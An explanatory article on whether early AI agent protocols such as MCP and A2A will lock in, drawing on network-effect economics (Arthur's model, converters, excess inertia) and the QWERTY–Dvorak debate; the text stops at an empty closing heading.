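# Path dependence and lock-in in protocols for connecting AI agents

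## What are agent protocols, and who says early designs will stick?

An agent protocol is a published set of rules by which AI agents call tools, exchange messages or delegate tasks. Two of them matter most at present. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an AI application to outside tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, connects one agent to another. Both are open standards, so anyone may read the specification and build software that follows it. Some researchers and companies predict that the early design choices in such protocols will be hard to undo. Economists study the same question for older standards under the names path dependence and lock-in.

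### Agents, tools and the cost of connecting them

*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a computational entity that perceives its environment, makes decisions and acts in pursuit of an objective. Today, a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, usually makes the decisions. Ordinary software runs the model in a loop. The model receives a request, produces a next step, receives the result, and continues until the task is complete.

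A language model on its own produces only text. Tool calling lets software act on some of that text. OpenAI introduced a widely copied form of it in 2023 under the name function calling. *A Survey of Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Ehtesham, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A developer gives the model a catalogue of functions, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema for its inputs. The model may then produce a correctly formatted call to one of these functions instead of an ordinary reply. The surrounding software, rather than the model, reads the call and runs the function.

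Even with function calling, each software framework described tools in its own way, so a tool written for one framework needed an adapter to work with another. Without a common standard, connecting each of 10 AI applications to each of 50 tools takes 10 × 50 = 500 connectors. With one, each application and each tool implements the standard once, which makes 10 + 50 = 60 implementations. The tutorial site Daily Dose of Data Science generalizes this as M × N integrations becoming M + N. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) gave the same justification when MCP launched, saying that every new data source needed its own custom implementation.

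The figure of 500 is an upper bound, since few applications need every tool. A common protocol still saves work, and it saves more as the market grows. Adding a fifty-first tool requires ten new connectors without a common protocol, but only one implementation with it. The standard might also be hard to leave, because a toolmaker who drops it for a better one loses all ten applications until they switch too.

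### One tool call and one delegation

The official documentation, Model Context Protocol (2026), gives the example of a request for the weather in San Francisco, which involves three pieces of software. The host is the AI application that the person uses. The server is the program that offers the weather tool. The host connects to each server through a client, a component it creates for that server.

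The client first requests the server's list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description and a schema of inputs. The tool in this example, "weather_current", requires a location and has a unit setting that defaults to metric. The host combines this list with those from its other servers and gives the combined list to the language model. When the model calls "weather_current" with the location San Francisco and imperial units, the host intercepts the call and routes it to the right server. The server runs the function and returns the result as a short text. The host passes this text to the model, which uses it to write the reply.

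Every request also specifies the MCP version the client is using. A server that does not support that version rejects the request and lists the versions it does support, and the client tries again with one they share. Two versions of the protocol can therefore be in use at once, provided that enough software supports both.

A2A instead covers exchanges between agents. In an example from IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?*, a company's inventory agent detects that a product is running low and notifies an order agent, which contacts outside suppliers' agents. *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, Google's launch post (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025), explains how such an exchange works. Each supplier's agent publishes an Agent Card, a structured file that describes what the agent can do. The order agent, as the client agent, reads the cards, picks a supplier and sends a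 task. The supplier's agent, as the remote agent, may finish the task at once or take hours or days, sending progress updates along the way. The output is called an artifact, which here might be a confirmed order.

The order agent can't see how the supplier's agent does its work. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* that this appeals to businesses, which need not reveal their plans, tools or prompts to each other, but that it also makes faults harder to trace and liability harder to assign. The supplier's agent may well use MCP to reach its own stock database, in which case the two protocols handle different parts of the same job and don't compete.

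### From two companies to one foundation

David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers began work on MCP at Anthropic in the summer of 2024 (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026, *Two Years of MCP Builders*), and the company published it on 25 November. Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 with more than 50 partner companies and described it as a complement to MCP. IBM had released a rival to A2A, the Agent Communication Protocol, a month earlier. It merged into A2A in August 2025, about five months after its release.

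On 9 December 2025 the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced a new body for agent standards, the Agentic AI Foundation. Anthropic gave it MCP. The launch announcement, Agentic AI Foundation (2025), named about 50 members, with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in the top tier. A2A, already a Linux Foundation project, reached its first stable version in March 2026 and moved to the new foundation on 17 August 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* reported that the foundation had more than 250 members by then. On 28 July, before A2A moved, the maintainers of MCP had released a revision that broke with part of the protocol's original design.

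### What the adoption figures count

The largest figure in circulation is the number of downloads of MCP's software development kits, the ready-made code programmers use to build MCP clients and servers. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report more than 700 million downloads in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from a little over 90 million in November 2025, and more than 5 billion since launch, across kits for five programming languages. Automated systems download the same kit again each time they rebuild a program, so one busy team can produce thousands of downloads in a month. The increase is good evidence that activity has grown, but download counts can't be converted into a number of users.

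Server counts have a similar weakness. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, a page from a site that tracks the market for agent services, listed 78,140 servers on 5 December 2026. Only 24,806 named a package with a readable install count. Those packages had about 99 million installs in 30 days, and ten listings accounted for 64 million of them, or 65 percent. Use of the other 53,334 servers is unknown. The number of listed servers is therefore weak evidence of a large investment in MCP.

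Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, show how much a raw count of projects can shrink after filtering. In June 2026 they searched GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, for 24 variants of MCP terminology and got 325,580 hits. Removing duplicates left 148,919 projects. They then dropped empty and inactive projects and kept those with at least three stars (a star is a reader's bookmark), three contributors or 50 recorded changes, which left 33,319. They manually checked 380 of these and found that 96.8 percent were genuine projects rather than toys. Requiring all three criteria would have left only 3,703 projects, about one ninetieth of the original hits. These counts exclude private code, which may well include much of what companies depend on.

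Tool calls are a closer measure of actual use. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level in August 2026. It doesn't give the number of calls, so the size of the January base is unknown. *Neon's Agents Pick MCP Over the CLI* (2026) reports that calls to the database company Neon's MCP server have risen by about 14 percent a week since August, a rate at which they double in a little over five weeks.

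Public figures on A2A's use are more limited. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports more than 150 supporting organisations and 22,000 GitHub stars. Neither figure measures how many agents delegate tasks through the protocol. Huawei's deployment is more telling evidence. The company has made A2A the standard link between Celia, its operating system's assistant, and the agents inside HarmonyOS apps. Huawei and the developers of those apps would have to coordinate to replace A2A there.

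### Five terms from the economics of standards

That last case depends on an installed base, the economists' term for the users, software and devices that already follow a standard. A country's wall sockets, and the lamps and kettles that plug into them, are an installed base. None of the adoption figures above measures MCP's installed base directly, though the 33,319 repositories come closer than the downloads.

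A standard has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A single telephone is useless, but each new subscriber gives the existing ones another person to call. With MCP, the effect runs between two groups. Toolmakers benefit when more applications support it, and application developers benefit when more tools do.

Switching cost is what a user must spend or give up to move from one standard to another. Someone who changes banks has to give the new account number to an employer, a landlord and the electricity company. Similarly, a firm that changes agent protocols has to rewrite its connectors, test them and repeat its security review.

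Lock-in occurs when users stay with a standard because each of them would lose too much by leaving, whether or not a better one exists. Everyone in a family may dislike the messaging app they share, but whoever leaves first stops receiving the family's messages. Path dependence means that an outcome depended on the order of earlier events and not only on the merits of the options. The first few people to cross a meadow choose a line more or less at random, and later walkers follow the trampled grass until it becomes a path.

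Path dependence and lock-in can occur separately, though people often treat them as the same thing. A path-dependent outcome need not last. People may follow a path that earlier walkers wore across a meadow, but if the owner mows the meadow, the next walkers may choose another route. Users can also be locked in to the best standard available, which does them little harm until something better appears.

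### Four claims in one prediction

The statement that early agent protocols will stick combines four claims, and different people make them:

1. The winning protocol will stay.
2. Design flaws inside it will stay.
3. Control over it will stay with a few companies.
4. The time for changing any of this is short.

Companies that have built on MCP tend to make the first claim, and they mean it as good news. At the foundation's launch, Anthropic's chief product officer, Mike Krieger, called MCP "the industry standard" for connecting AI systems to data and tools. Swami Sivasubramanian of Amazon Web Services said that under neutral ownership "developers can invest confidently in this universal standard". Both companies sell services that work with MCP and gain when others commit to it, and their statements are partly attempts to make MCP the lasting standard they describe. That is a reasonable strategy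 when there are network effects, because adopting a standard becomes the safe choice if everyone expects it to last.

Not all researchers see a winner. In *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) worried instead about duplicated and incompatible efforts, and described MCP and its neighbours as "still in formative stages". They wrote in September 2025, before the foundation existed and before most of the downloads. Xiong and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, doubt that the protocols are all competing for the same role. They see a layered stack, in which MCP connects agents to tools and A2A connects agents to other agents. This is a good reason to doubt that either protocol will drive out the other, but it does not settle the first claim, because each layer could still end up with a lasting winner.

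In a third forecast, it matters less which protocol wins. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) predicts that by 2030 MCP, A2A and a third protocol from the company Fetch.ai will either have converged or be connected by a common gateway. Such a gateway is an adapter, software that lets users of one standard work with users of another. If it worked well, a firm could keep its old protocol and still reach everyone else. The paper is built around Agentverse, the platform on which Fetch.ai's protocol runs, and proposes it as the gateway.

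*The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (Morabito and Tatipamula, 2026) states the second claim most clearly. It warns of "agentic ossification", in which methods of identity, communication and safety become fixed in proprietary systems or premature standards before anyone understands the consequences. The paper attributes this risk to a mismatch of lifespans, since models, prompts and tool interfaces change within days or weeks, while robots, vehicles and medical devices stay in service for years or decades. A protocol built into such a machine has to last as long as the machine does, or someone has to pay to upgrade and recertify the machine.

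The argument is strong for the machines it describes but weaker for a chatbot that reads a calendar, because the operator can replace that software overnight. Most of the MCP use recorded in the adoption figures is of this second kind. The July 2026 revision also shows that MCP's maintainers are willing to change its foundations. Tatipamula is a chief technology officer at Ericsson, which sells network equipment and belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, so his employer has no obvious reason to want the protocols to fail.

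Yuan and colleagues' survey of 18 agent protocols identifies some possible flaws. It found that most of the protocols handle the transport and format of messages well but do little to ensure that both sides understand a message in the same way. For example, an instruction to book a flight to Springfield will arrive intact and correctly formatted, but the protocols have no standard step for asking which Springfield is meant. Developers fill the gap with their own prompts and wrappers, and the survey treats the resulting maintenance burden as technical debt, meaning shortcuts that create more work later. A missing feature like this may be easier to fix than a bad one, because a later version can add it without breaking what already works.

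The most confident statement of the third claim comes from Salesforce, which sells agents to businesses and hopes to benefit. In the company's *Taming the ‘Agentic Wild West’*, its chief scientist, Silvio Savarese, promises "tremendous competitive advantage" to organisations that help shape the new standards and says they will establish "enduring leadership in the AI economy". He also says that Salesforce developed the idea of the Agent Card and that Google adopted it for A2A, which would make Salesforce one of those organisations. He offers an analogy with the early internet but no example of a firm that helped write a standard and kept its lead because of it.

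Dane Knecht, chief technology officer of Cloudflare, draws the opposite lesson from the same protocols. He said at the foundation's launch that open standards like MCP let anyone build agents "without the fear of vendor lock-in". Cloudflare hosts MCP servers for its customers, so it has an interest in reassuring them. The disagreement is partly about what there is to control. An open specification makes it easier to change suppliers, which is Knecht's point, but it doesn't settle who decides on the next version or who owns the applications through which people reach the tools. PostHog, which makes software for analysing products, has published figures that bear on the question of ownership. Its *MCP leaderboard* shows which companies' models call its server. In one week Anthropic's models made 64.8 percent of the calls and OpenAI's 32.1 percent. The figures cover a single server, and most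 of the agents report their own model, but they show how an open protocol can coexist with a concentrated market.

The fourth claim makes the other three urgent. Morabito and Tatipamula fear the "premature dominance of proprietary protocols", and Savarese tells business leaders that standardisation will accelerate rapidly. Both imply a window in which a different standard or design can still be adopted at modest cost, but they measure it differently. Morabito and Tatipamula measure it by the service life of equipment, since a hospital robot that enters service in 2027 may still depend on the same protocol in 2040. Savarese measures it by market position, which a company could win or lose within a few product cycles. The window might close early for robots and stay open for office software, or it might close for newcomers who want to write a rival standard while the maintainers of the existing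 one can still revise it.

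## How can an early lead become permanent?

Anyone who predicts that early protocols will stick has to explain why a protocol that is slightly ahead in its first months should still be ahead years later. The economist W. Brian Arthur proposed the best-known explanation. He imagined an island where cars arrive all at about the same time and no law sets which side of the road to drive on. Drivers start out on both sides, more or less at random. Once one side is far enough ahead, everyone drives on that side. The winning side need not be the better one, and an accident as small as a dog running into the road may have decided the outcome.

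Arthur (1983) turned this idea into a mathematical model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, Page counts more than 13,000 citations of the version Arthur published in 1989.

### Arthur's model, one developer at a time

The model has two technologies and two types of adopter. Here the technologies are protocols A and B, and the adopters are developers, half of whom prefer A and half B, perhaps because of the programming tools they already use. They arrive one at a time in random order, and each permanently adopts whichever protocol is worth more to them at that moment.

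A protocol's worth has two parts, a personal preference and a network effect. Suppose that each developer values the favourite protocol at 4.5 extra, and values either protocol at 1 for every developer who has already adopted it. A developer who prefers B then makes this comparison:

- B is worth 4.5 + the number of earlier B adopters.
- A is worth the number of earlier A adopters.

If A has 8 adopters and B has 4, a developer who prefers B values B at 8.5 and A at 8, so they pick B. If A has 9 adopters and B still has 4, A is worth more to them. Developers who prefer A choose it in either case. So once A leads by 5, every newcomer of either type picks A, and its lead keeps growing. The same happens for B if it gets 5 ahead.

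Until one protocol is 5 ahead, each newcomer picks the protocol it prefers, so the lead rises or falls by one with equal probability. This is a random walk, and the two points where it ends, a lead of 5 for either protocol, are called absorbing barriers. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a restatement of the 1989 paper, refers readers to the gambler's ruin, an old problem with the same mathematics. Two players start with 5 coins each and bet one coin on every toss until one of them holds all ten.

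Let T(d) be the average number of further adoptions before lock-in when the lead is d. One more developer arrives, and the lead becomes either d + 1 or d − 1, so

T(d) = 1 + ½T(d + 1) + ½T(d − 1), with T(5) = T(−5) = 0.

From a lead of d, lock-in takes an average of T(d) = 25 − d² more adoptions, or 25 from a level start. The chance that A wins from a lead of d is (5 + d)/10, so a lead of 3 gives A an 80 percent chance of taking the whole future market, even though half of the developers prefer B. Someone who knew every developer's preferences could predict that one protocol would take over, but would also need to know the order of arrival to predict which one.

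Without the network effect, the order of arrival would hardly matter. Each developer would choose the technology they preferred, and the market would settle into a roughly even split. The split would be just as stable if technologies became less attractive as more people used them, as when hydroelectric power becomes more expensive because the best dam sites are already in use. Only the version with the network effect is path dependent in the formal sense of David's *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (2000), because history changes the long-run distribution of outcomes only in that version.

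Lock-in also makes small subsidies ineffective. When A leads by 20, a subsidy for B must exceed 15.5 per developer to win back even those who prefer B, and 24.5 to attract those who prefer A. Each further adoption of A raises both figures by 1. Arthur says a government that wants to keep both technologies in use faces a razor's edge, because a small subsidy does nothing and a large one drives out the leader.

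The protocol that wins this way can still be a good choice. David insists that path dependence is distinct from inefficiency, and in the example the two protocols are equally good on average. But Arthur shows that a bad outcome can arise even when all developers want the same thing. Suppose that A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 with each adoption, while B starts at 8 but would gain 3. The first developer sensibly picks A. The second compares 11 with 8 and does the same, as does everyone after that, because nobody has a reason to try B first. After ten adoptions, A is worth 20 to the next developer, but B would have been worth 38 after the same number.

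The figure of 25 depends on the ratio between preferences and the network effect. If each earlier adopter were worth 0.1 instead of 1, lock-in would need a lead of 46 and would take 2,116 adoptions on average. This ratio can't be determined from MCP's adoption figures, so the model can't be used to date a lock-in to MCP. Arthur wrote that it "remains to be empirically proven" whether the theory applies to parts of the economy.

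### What an adapter changes

In Arthur's model, developers get no value from people who chose the other protocol. An adapter gives them a fraction k of the value they would get if those people had chosen the same protocol. The network value of A then depends on the number of A adopters plus k times the number of B adopters, and the reverse holds for B. For a newcomer comparing the two, the advantage from A's lead is multiplied by (1 − k), so lock-in requires a lead greater than 4.5/(1 − k).

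| Share preserved (k) | Lead needed for lock-in | Average adoptions before lock-in | Chance that a lead of 3 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 25 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 8 | 64 | 69% |
| 0.8 | 23 | 529 | 57% |
| 0.96 | 113 | 12,769 | 51% |
| 1 | never | never | no lock-in |

The average wait for lock-in grows with the square of the lead it requires, so the last improvements to an adapter have the largest effect. At k = 0.8, a protocol with an early lead of 3 has little more than an even chance of winning. If only 200 developers ever arrive, most contests will end with both protocols still in use. With a perfect adapter, the network effect favours neither protocol, and all developers can keep using the one they prefer indefinitely.

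The calculation assumes an adapter that is free, works in both directions and exists from the start. Real adapters are usually imperfect. Choi (1995), in *The Provision of (Two-Way) Converters in the Transition Process*, cites a processor that Apple, IBM and Motorola had recently introduced. It was estimated to outperform Intel's most advanced chip, but when it ran Intel software through a converter, it was no faster than a basic Intel 486, an older model.

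### Why users may stay when all would gain by moving

In Arthur's model, developers choose a protocol once, when they arrive. People who already use a protocol face a different problem because they have partners on it. Suppose a user has 100 partners, each worth 1 to that user. A new protocol is better by 30, regardless of who else uses it, and costs 5 to adopt.

- If the user moves alone, the result is 30 − 5 − 100 = −75.
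- If everyone moves together, each user gains 30 − 5 = 25.
- If the user moves alone with an adapter at k = 0.8, the loss of partners shrinks to 20, and the result is 30 − 5 − 20 = 5.

Without an adapter, nobody wants to move first, although all 101 users would be better off on the new protocol. Economists call this excess inertia. It would end by itself once 38 of a user's partners had moved, because staying would then be worth 62 and moving 63. With an adapter that preserves more than 75 percent of the old network's value, a user gains by moving even if nobody else does.

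The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner developed this idea in papers of 1985 and 1986. Their 1986 paper, *Installed Base and Compatibility*, considers a transition that has to be gradual because people already use an older standard. The first people to adopt the new standard bear an unfair share of the burden, since they spend the longest time cut off from everyone else. Greenstein (1994), in *Invisible Hands Versus Invisible Advisors*, writes that potential adopters therefore "sit on the fence" until a large fraction of the others have chosen, after which adoption may spread very quickly. It may also never start, if most people are only lukewarm about a standard whose technical merits are uncertain.

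The loss of 75 assumes that the user counts only partners who have already moved. A user who expects the others to follow within a month will treat most of the loss as temporary and may go first. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) models consumers who choose according to the network size they expect each product to reach. The market is in equilibrium when those expectations come true, and more than one set of expectations can come true. Suppose 100 new developers choose at the same moment between an old protocol and a new one that is better by 30. If each expects the other 99 to pick the old protocol, the old one is worth 99 and the new one 30, so they all pick the old one. If each expects the others to pick the new protocol, the new one is worth 129 and the old one nothing, so they all pick the new one.

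Companies therefore have a reason to influence beliefs as well as products. Farrell and Saloner found that announcing a product before it is ready can be critical to whether an innovation succeeds. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) gives an example from home video, where the announcement of a format called DIVX was enough to make buyers wait and temporarily slowed the adoption of DVD.

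### Moving too fast

The opposite failure is excess momentum, in which a market leaves an old standard although the move does more harm than good. This can happen because newcomers don't count what existing users lose. Suppose that 100 developers use an old protocol and can't afford to replace it, and that 200 newcomers are about to choose. If the newcomers join the old protocol, everyone has 299 partners. If they choose a new one, they have only 199 partners each, but its other advantages are worth as much to each of them as 110 partners. Each newcomer therefore gains the equivalent of 10 partners, or 2,000 in total. Each existing user is left with 99 partners instead of 299, a loss of 20,000 in total.

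Greenstein quotes Farrell's point that somebody who declines to buy a better mousetrap is no worse off because it exists, but somebody who declines a new operating system loses out when millions of others adopt it. An adapter would change the balance of gains and losses here too. At k = 0.8, each newcomer gains 90 by choosing the new protocol and each existing user loses 40, for a net gain of 14,000.

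Excess momentum, in which users switch to a new protocol too readily, complicates any warning about lock-in. A slow transition may protect people who have good reasons to stay, such as the operators of robots and medical devices. Establishing excess inertia therefore requires showing both that users have not moved and that, as a group, they would gain more than they would lose by moving.

### Who supplies the adapter?

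Adapters only help in the examples so far, but Farrell and Saloner (1992) found in *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces* that they can make matters worse. In a simple case, two firms run 50 agents each. Each agent is worth 1 to its firm for every agent on its protocol, itself included, plus 12 if that protocol is the firm's favourite. Both firms use A, the first firm's favourite, so the first gets 112 per agent and the second gets 100. Without an adapter, the second firm would get only 62 by switching to B. With a free adapter at k = 0.8, it would get 50 + 40 + 12 = 102, so it switches. The first firm then falls from 112 to 102, losing more than the second gains, because the adapter made it attractive for the second firm to give up full compatibility.

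Users of two competing technologies may also delay buying an adapter because each group would like the other to pay for it. In Choi's model, a new technology appears beside an old one and gains users at a steady rate. A two-way adapter helps both groups, whoever buys it. If users of the old technology expect no help from the newcomers, they wait until the yearly benefit of reaching the new network equals the yearly interest on the adapter's price. For example, if an adapter costs 100, interest is 10 percent, and each reachable newcomer is worth 0.8 a year, they wait for 12.5 newcomers, which takes two and a half years at five arrivals a year. Choi shows that half that wait would be best for the two groups together, because the buyers ignore the benefit to the newcomers.

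If the old installed base is large enough, newcomers instead buy adapters when they arrive. In Choi's model, they keep buying them even after their own network becomes the larger one, so the old network's early lead continues to cost them money. The wait in the example is proportional to the price of adapters. If that price fell to a tenth, the wait would drop from 30 months to three, so it matters whether AI can now write adapters cheaply.

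A company that controls one of the technologies may prefer that no good adapter exists. Farrell and Saloner found in a 1992 paper that a sole supplier may have an incentive to make conversion costly. Greenstein, drawing on Katz and Shapiro, makes the related point that a large vendor wants compatibility less than its small rivals do, since it gains few extra customers and exposes itself to more competition. Farrell and Simcoe describe how the games company Atari built a converter to let its customers play games written for Nintendo's console. Nintendo blocked the converter with intellectual property rights in an encryption chip inside each game.

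Other models give more optimistic results. *Compatibility and Proprietary Standards* found that an incumbent and an entrant will agree to offer cheap converters unless network effects are very large, because converters soften price competition and both firms earn more. In Chen, Doraszelski and Harrington (2009), firms set prices and choose whether to make their products compatible. When network effects were not too strong and the firms started at similar sizes, they chose compatibility, and a firm that fell behind cut its prices until it caught up. Both results weaken when network effects are strongest, which is also when an early lead does the most damage.

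### The assumptions behind lock-in

Arthur's result depends on four main assumptions: adoption is irreversible, the network effect keeps growing, nobody coordinates the users or sponsors a rival, and the quality of each technology changes only through adoption. Agent protocols satisfy some of these assumptions better than others.

Greenstein objected that models of this kind assume stricter irreversibility than real technologies warrant, and asked whether lock-in comes in degrees. Software is easier to replace than a railway, but letting developers change their minds does not by itself help the trailing protocol recover. If A leads by 50, a B user who reconsiders will also pick A. It helps more if users can run both protocols at once, which Farrell and Simcoe call multi-homing. Most shops do this when they accept several kinds of payment card. The user with 100 partners could adopt the new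 protocol while keeping the old one running, and would benefit as long as maintaining both costs less than 25.

The network effect may also level off, and Arthur accepted that two technologies can then share a market. If only the first four adopters of a protocol add to its value, A's lead is never worth more than 4. Developers value their favourite protocol by an extra 4.5, so both protocols survive. If the first 1,000 adopters added value, the effect would level off too late to help B, which would have stopped growing long before A reached that number. MCP's network effect may level off early. Ten servers account for most of the measured installs, so an application that can reach those ten already has much of what its users want, and a rival protocol might need only a small fraction of MCP's listed servers to compete.

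In the simple case, coordination removes excess inertia, since all 101 users gain 25 if they agree to move on the same day. Agreement is harder when there are several new designs and each firm profits from its own. Farrell and Simcoe compare negotiation in a standards body with an open contest in the market. They find that, in theory, the standards body reaches a common standard more often, but the contest picks a winner sooner. A dominant company can be faster than either, but it may not choose the best design. The Agentic AI Foundation gives the main companies a place to negotiate, which the developers in Arthur's model lack.

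The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who also dispute that the QWERTY keyboard is an example of lock-in, see sponsors, the owners of technologies, as the most important factor. As Farrell and Simcoe summarise their view, markets will typically settle on the best available technology as long as the benefits of changing exceed the switching costs. The owner of a better technology can pay people to switch and recover the money later. In the example with 101 users, the owner would have to pay the first user 75 to switch, the second 73, and so on down to 1 for the thirty-eighth, after which the rest would switch without payment. These payments total 1,444. The users together gain 2,525 from switching, so an owner who could charge them even 60 percent of that gain would make a profit.

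This is a strong objection to Arthur's model, in which nobody owns the competing technologies. It is weaker for open protocols, because the developer of a better one could not charge for its use and so would have no direct way to recover the 1,444. A large company might still pay if it expected to earn the money from complements such as hosting. The incumbent's sponsors can spend money too, and Farrell and Saloner found in 1986 that a temporary price cut can keep a rival out permanently.

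The quality of a protocol can also change. Suppose that B improves by 10 for everyone when A leads by only 5. Even developers who prefer A will now pick B, and the lead will start to shrink. At a lead of 50, the improvement would have to exceed 54.5 to have the same effect, or 14.5 with an adapter at k = 0.8. In this model, each adoption of the leader adds to the improvement a rival needs, and adapters reduce the amount it adds, but there is no particular date after which a rival can no longer catch up.

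The leading protocol can also improve, so users may get a better design without switching, but its installed base limits how much it can improve. When American engineers planned high-definition television, many observers thought it would be too costly to abandon existing colour sets. According to Greenstein, these observers recommended a standard that would work with those sets, even if picture quality was somewhat worse.

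## Does the QWERTY keyboard show that inferior standards survive?

In theory, an inferior standard can take over a market, and users may stay with it even when they would all gain by switching. Economists debating whether this happens in practice have focused mostly on the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from the early 1870s. Its best-known rival is the Dvorak keyboard, which August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1936. The Dvorak layout puts the vowels on the left and the most common consonants on the right so that typists alternate hands.

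### David's account

The economic historian Paul David brought QWERTY into economics with *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). In his account, Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. In Sholes's machine, each letter sat at the end of a metal typebar, and pressing a key swung the bar up against the underside of the paper. Two bars could jam if the typist pressed their keys in quick succession. The typist couldn't see the printing point, so a stuck bar might print the same letter repeatedly before the typist noticed. Sholes started with an alphabetical keyboard and spent about six years rearranging it to reduce the jams. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873, and its mechanics completed the layout.

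Few people had a stake in QWERTY at first. The machine cost $125, and David estimates that the country had little more than 5,000 of them at the start of the 1880s. Competitors soon offered machines that had no typebars to jam. Two of these, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, came with the "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held the letters DHIATENSOR, which can spell more than 70 percent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, and between 1895 and 1905 the main producers of machines without typebars began to offer it as an option.

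David's explanation is touch typing, in which typists memorise the keys instead of looking for them. The method appeared in the late 1880s, and its developers designed it for Remington's keyboard. From then on, three conditions favoured QWERTY:

- **Technical interrelatedness.** A machine was useful only with a typist who knew its layout. Offices bought the machines, but the typists owned the skill.
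- **Economies of scale.** If 60 of the 100 typists in a town knew QWERTY, an office with a QWERTY machine had 60 people to hire from. The more offices bought one, the more reason the next student had to learn it.
- **Quasi-irreversibility of investment.** Typists could not easily unlearn a layout. Manufacturers could change the keys on their machines cheaply, so they adapted the machines to the typists.

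David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". His evidence that QWERTY was the wrong system came largely from Dvorak's keyboard. He wrote that Dvorak typists had long held most of the speed records, and that US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that retraining paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. The rest of his account explains why QWERTY lasted, and that explanation could be correct even if QWERTY were the best layout available.

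### The Navy's typists and the government's typists

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak. They retold their case for general readers in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) and described their long search for the Navy report. Several authors had cited the report, but neither the Navy Library nor the Library of Congress could produce it. Liebowitz and Margolis eventually found a copy at Dvorak International.

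In the Navy experiment, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak keyboards for two hours a day, and after 83 hours their average speed had risen 75 percent, from 32 to 56 words a minute. Another 18 typists took further training on QWERTY and improved by 28 percent, from 29 words a minute to about 37. Liebowitz and Margolis found that the report gave intelligence and dexterity scores only for the Dvorak group and didn't explain how the Navy had chosen either group. The experimenters also compared the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, but compared the average of the QWERTY typists' first four tests with the average of their last four, which hid any progress within each set of four.

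Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that the averaging at the start alone removed almost half of the QWERTY group's gain. Without it, the group would have gained about 15 words a minute instead of 8. The Dvorak group gained 24, so its lead would shrink from 16 words a minute to about 9, and the choice of typists might explain some of the remaining difference.

Dvorak also had a personal interest in the result. He was the Navy's leading expert on time and motion studies, he owned the patent, and he had received at least $130,000 from the Carnegie Commission for Education for earlier research. Galbraith and Kay write in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) that he conducted the study and wrote the report. The Navy then ordered several thousand Dvorak typewriters, but the Treasury blocked the order.

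In the 1950s, the US government considered changing its keyboards, and its General Services Administration commissioned a new test from Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University. Strong retrained ten government typists on Dvorak for four hours a day. They needed well over 100 hours to regain their old speeds, while *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a favourable account, gives 52 hours for the Navy's typists. Strong then added ten QWERTY typists of equal skill and trained the two groups in parallel, each on its own layout. The Dvorak typists improved more slowly and were less accurate. Strong's 1956 report advised against the change.

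Liebowitz and Margolis consider this the most compelling evidence against Dvorak, although Lewin (2001), in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, notes that they don't think it's faultless. The sample was small, with ten typists in each group. The Dvorak typists also began the second phase having just finished 100 hours of practice, while the QWERTY typists were starting a new course and may have had easier gains ahead of them. The most important limit is that all 20 already knew QWERTY, so Strong's result is relevant to whether an office should retrain its staff but can't settle which layout a beginner should learn.

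Later research suggests that Dvorak is slightly faster than QWERTY. In 1973, six typists at the manufacturer Western Electric were 2.6 percent faster on Dvorak after 104 hours of training than they had been on QWERTY. *Comparing the Use of the Dvorak and QWERTY Keyboards by Young Children* found that even children who had not become proficient touch typists typed accurate answers faster on Dvorak. In *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, Kay (2011) lists three estimates from the ergonomic studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis. They put Dvorak ahead by 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent. Liebowitz and Margolis saw no clear advantage in such figures, but Kay objected that a lead of that size would normally let a product beat its rivals unless something prevented people from adopting it.

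A real advantage of this size might go unused partly because the time spent retraining takes years to recover. Suppose that retraining takes 100 hours and that a typist types for 500 hours a year. A typist who becomes 6.2 percent faster saves about 29 hours a year and recovers the 100 hours in three and a half years. At 2.3 percent, it takes about nine years. Many typists would change jobs before then and take the skill with them, which is why David thought employers had little reason to pay for retraining. But his argument doesn't work for the Navy's figure of ten days. Retraining would then pay for itself at least 23 times in a year, and Liebowitz and Margolis reasonably doubt that employers with large typing pools would all have turned that down.

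### Typing contests and rival keyboards

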